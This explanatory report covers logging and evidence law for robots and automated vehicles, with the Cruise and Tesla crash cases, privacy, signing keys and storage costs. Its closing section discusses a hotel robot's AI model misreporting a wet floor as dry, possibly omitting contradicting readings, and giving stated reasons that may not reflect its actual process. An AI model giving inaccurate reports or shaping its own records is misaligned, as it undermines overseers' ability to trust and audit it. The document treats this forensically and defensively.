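These logging rules won't apply directly to many robots. *ARC* (2026) points out that working near people doesn't by itself make a robot high-risk. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of most of the AI Act. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amendments, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements, including ones on logs, to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

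The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, as a note from the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms. It requires machinery to collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate changes to the software that keeps it compliant. Machinery must also make it possible to keep a log of safety-software versions for five years, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year. These two records serve only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks, so they may be of little direct use to an injured guest.

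The new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) is more useful to the guest. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so a robot already at work falls under the older rules. *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption*, by the law firm Sidley, notes that the directive expressly treats software as a product and that a claim can succeed even if the product complied with the AI Act.

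Under the directive, a person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. The presumption after a refusal resembles AliDrone's rule that gaps in the record count against the drone operator, except that a court must first order disclosure.

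The rules for cars are more specific. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a data storage system that records when the automation switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. The stored data must be adequately protected against manipulation.

| Law | Evidence | Application |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
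| Machinery Regulation | Software changes and safety decisions | From 20 January 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Whatever relevant evidence a court orders the manufacturer to disclose | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Changes of control and emergency manoeuvres | Already applies |

None of these laws requires cryptographic proof, such as a signed log or remote attestation. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, observe that Article 12 requires logs but doesn't require them to be tamper-evident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) finds that the AI Act suggests a need to attest model versions but doesn't define how. European lawmakers have been more specific elsewhere, in the rules on signed tachograph data.

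Technical standards could still fill the gap. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the Act's harmonised standards, on quality management, has appeared. In the meantime, manufacturers have a reason to sign their records voluntarily, because a court is more likely to believe a rebuttal based on evidence the manufacturer couldn't have edited.

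### Cruise's video and its written report

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the dragging to software that misclassified the situation and moved the robotaxi when it should have stayed still.

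Cruise had video of the dragging, and more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met regulators the next day. Its staff played the video at these meetings but didn't mention the dragging. A review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that the staff had meant to rely on the video instead of describing the dragging, and that a poor internet connection probably kept some regulators from seeing all of the video clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to the federal road safety agency.

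California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty over its incomplete crash reports. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Signing the video wouldn't have solved this problem. The recording was genuine, and its signature would have been valid even though half the room couldn't see the video. Ghanem and Al-Bander also distinguish a record's integrity from its coverage. They propose that every important record state whether the observation finished, what it was meant to cover and what was left out. Under this rule, a written report would have had to account for the seconds after the robotaxi first stopped.

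### The crash file in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, drove off the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

Within minutes of the crash, the Tesla uploaded a file of video and other data to the company's servers and deleted its own copy. During the lawsuit, Tesla said it couldn't find the file. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered data from the car's computer, including evidence of the upload, and Tesla eventually found the file on its servers. The company said it had made an honest mistake and denied hiding the data.

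In August 2025, a federal jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to the driver. It awarded $129 million in compensation, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and another $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla disputed the verdict.

The main problem was that Tesla held the only complete copy of evidence that could be used against it. A signature would have shown that the file came from the car, but only once somebody had produced the file. If the car had also sent a hash of the file to an insurer or public authority, the recipient would have known within minutes that the file existed. The hash wouldn't have revealed the file's contents, but Tesla would have found it much harder to claim for years that it had nothing to disclose.

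The data could help show what the car detected and what the driver did. It couldn't determine the 33%/67% split of responsibility, because that required the jury to judge how much a driver may rely on a system called Autopilot.

### Recording guests and staff

A recorder used to explain an accident will also capture people who have nothing to do with it. *Physical AI*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes how robots with cameras continuously process data about their surroundings. In a hotel, that includes data about guests in their rooms and the staff who clean around the robot. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* left open how to protect this information. An employer could also use accident records to check how long a cleaner takes to clean each room.

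A robot can intrude less on people's privacy by quickly overwriting its footage unless there is an accident or complaint. It can also record moisture readings and positions instead of video. A hotel that needs longer storage can encrypt the footage and give the key to somebody outside the company, who releases the key only for a specific incident.

These measures also limit what a robot can prove. If it overwrites its footage every hour, it can't use that footage next week to prove that it never entered a bedroom. For that claim, a position log is usually the better compromise because it doesn't show who was in the room. The contract should also forbid the employer from using the log to assess staff, since encryption won't stop an employer who has legitimate access.

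### Keys, selective disclosure and cost

The manufacturer may be a defendant, yet it often designs the recorder, installs its signing key and supplies the software that reads the data. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have altered it. An agent's own account gets the lowest grade, followed by logs that its provider controls. Evidence ranks higher if an outside witness holds a fingerprint of the log, and highest if protected hardware also prevents anyone from fabricating entries. They also grade the auditor's independence, and the lowest grade determines the overall grade.

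An outside witness is therefore a sensible minimum. For expensive equipment, the manufacturer and the customer could each install a signing chip, as in Simmons's plan for monitoring weapons tests. Someone must still decide who may issue and revoke the keys. *ARC* does not settle this, but suggests accredited companies, industry groups and regulators as candidates.

Good evidence can also protect the wrong party. A robot's owner might publish the record whenever it clears the robot and report a technical fault whenever it doesn't. An attestation that the approved program ran could also draw attention away from defects in that program and towards the cleaner who forgot the wet-floor sign. The hotel should insist that the recorder saves the same data after every accident, and that both sides get it at the same time. The Product Liability Directive's presumption makes withholding evidence risky,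 but only in claims under that directive, which only natural persons can bring, so it doesn't help a hotel claiming for its own losses.

Small companies should be able to afford the storage itself. Temel estimates that full decision records take up 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes per robot per day, and that a fleet of 100,000 robots would need more than 30 petabytes for six months. Six months of records for a single robot would take up roughly 300 to 760 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. These figures don't include video.

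Temel suggests saving space by keeping full details for 24 hours, and after that only for decisions the system has flagged. In the hotel, the space saved would not be worth the lost detail. The robot reported a dry floor, so the system would not have flagged the decision, and a guest who complained after three days would find only a summary.

For a small company, expert analysis is likely to cost more than disks. The Omnibus simplifies documentation for smaller businesses, but it doesn't make forensic examinations cheap. A common data format would help, as would placing most of the duty on the manufacturer, which can spread the cost of a recorder over every robot it sells.

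### When the robot's AI misreports

The robot may have reported a dry floor because its sensor was wrong, or because its AI model ignored a correct reading. A record can distinguish between these explanations if it contains the model's attested identity, its instructions, the sensor readings it received and the exact report it sent. If the moisture reading was high and the model still reported "dry", the signature on the false report shows that the mistake came from this robot's software and that nobody inserted it later.

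The model shouldn't control the recorder, because it could then leave out readings that contradict its report. A separate program should copy the readings before the model receives them.

Even a complete record doesn't show why the model misreported. Some systems also store a written reason, such as "no reflections visible, floor appears dry", but the same model generates that reason, and it may not describe what produced the report.

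An investigator can learn more by running the model many times on the same inputs. Sokolov notes that one run is weak evidence, because a model that chooses its words partly at random may not repeat its original answer. If the model reports a dry floor in 40 of 100 runs, the problem is systematic. If it never does, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which in a large hotel would mean several wet corridors reported as dry each month.

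The guest can only claim against a person or a company, so an investigator should also find out what the companies knew. If earlier records show that the model often reported wet floors as dry, and the owner still let corridors reopen based on its reports, those records are evidence against the owner.
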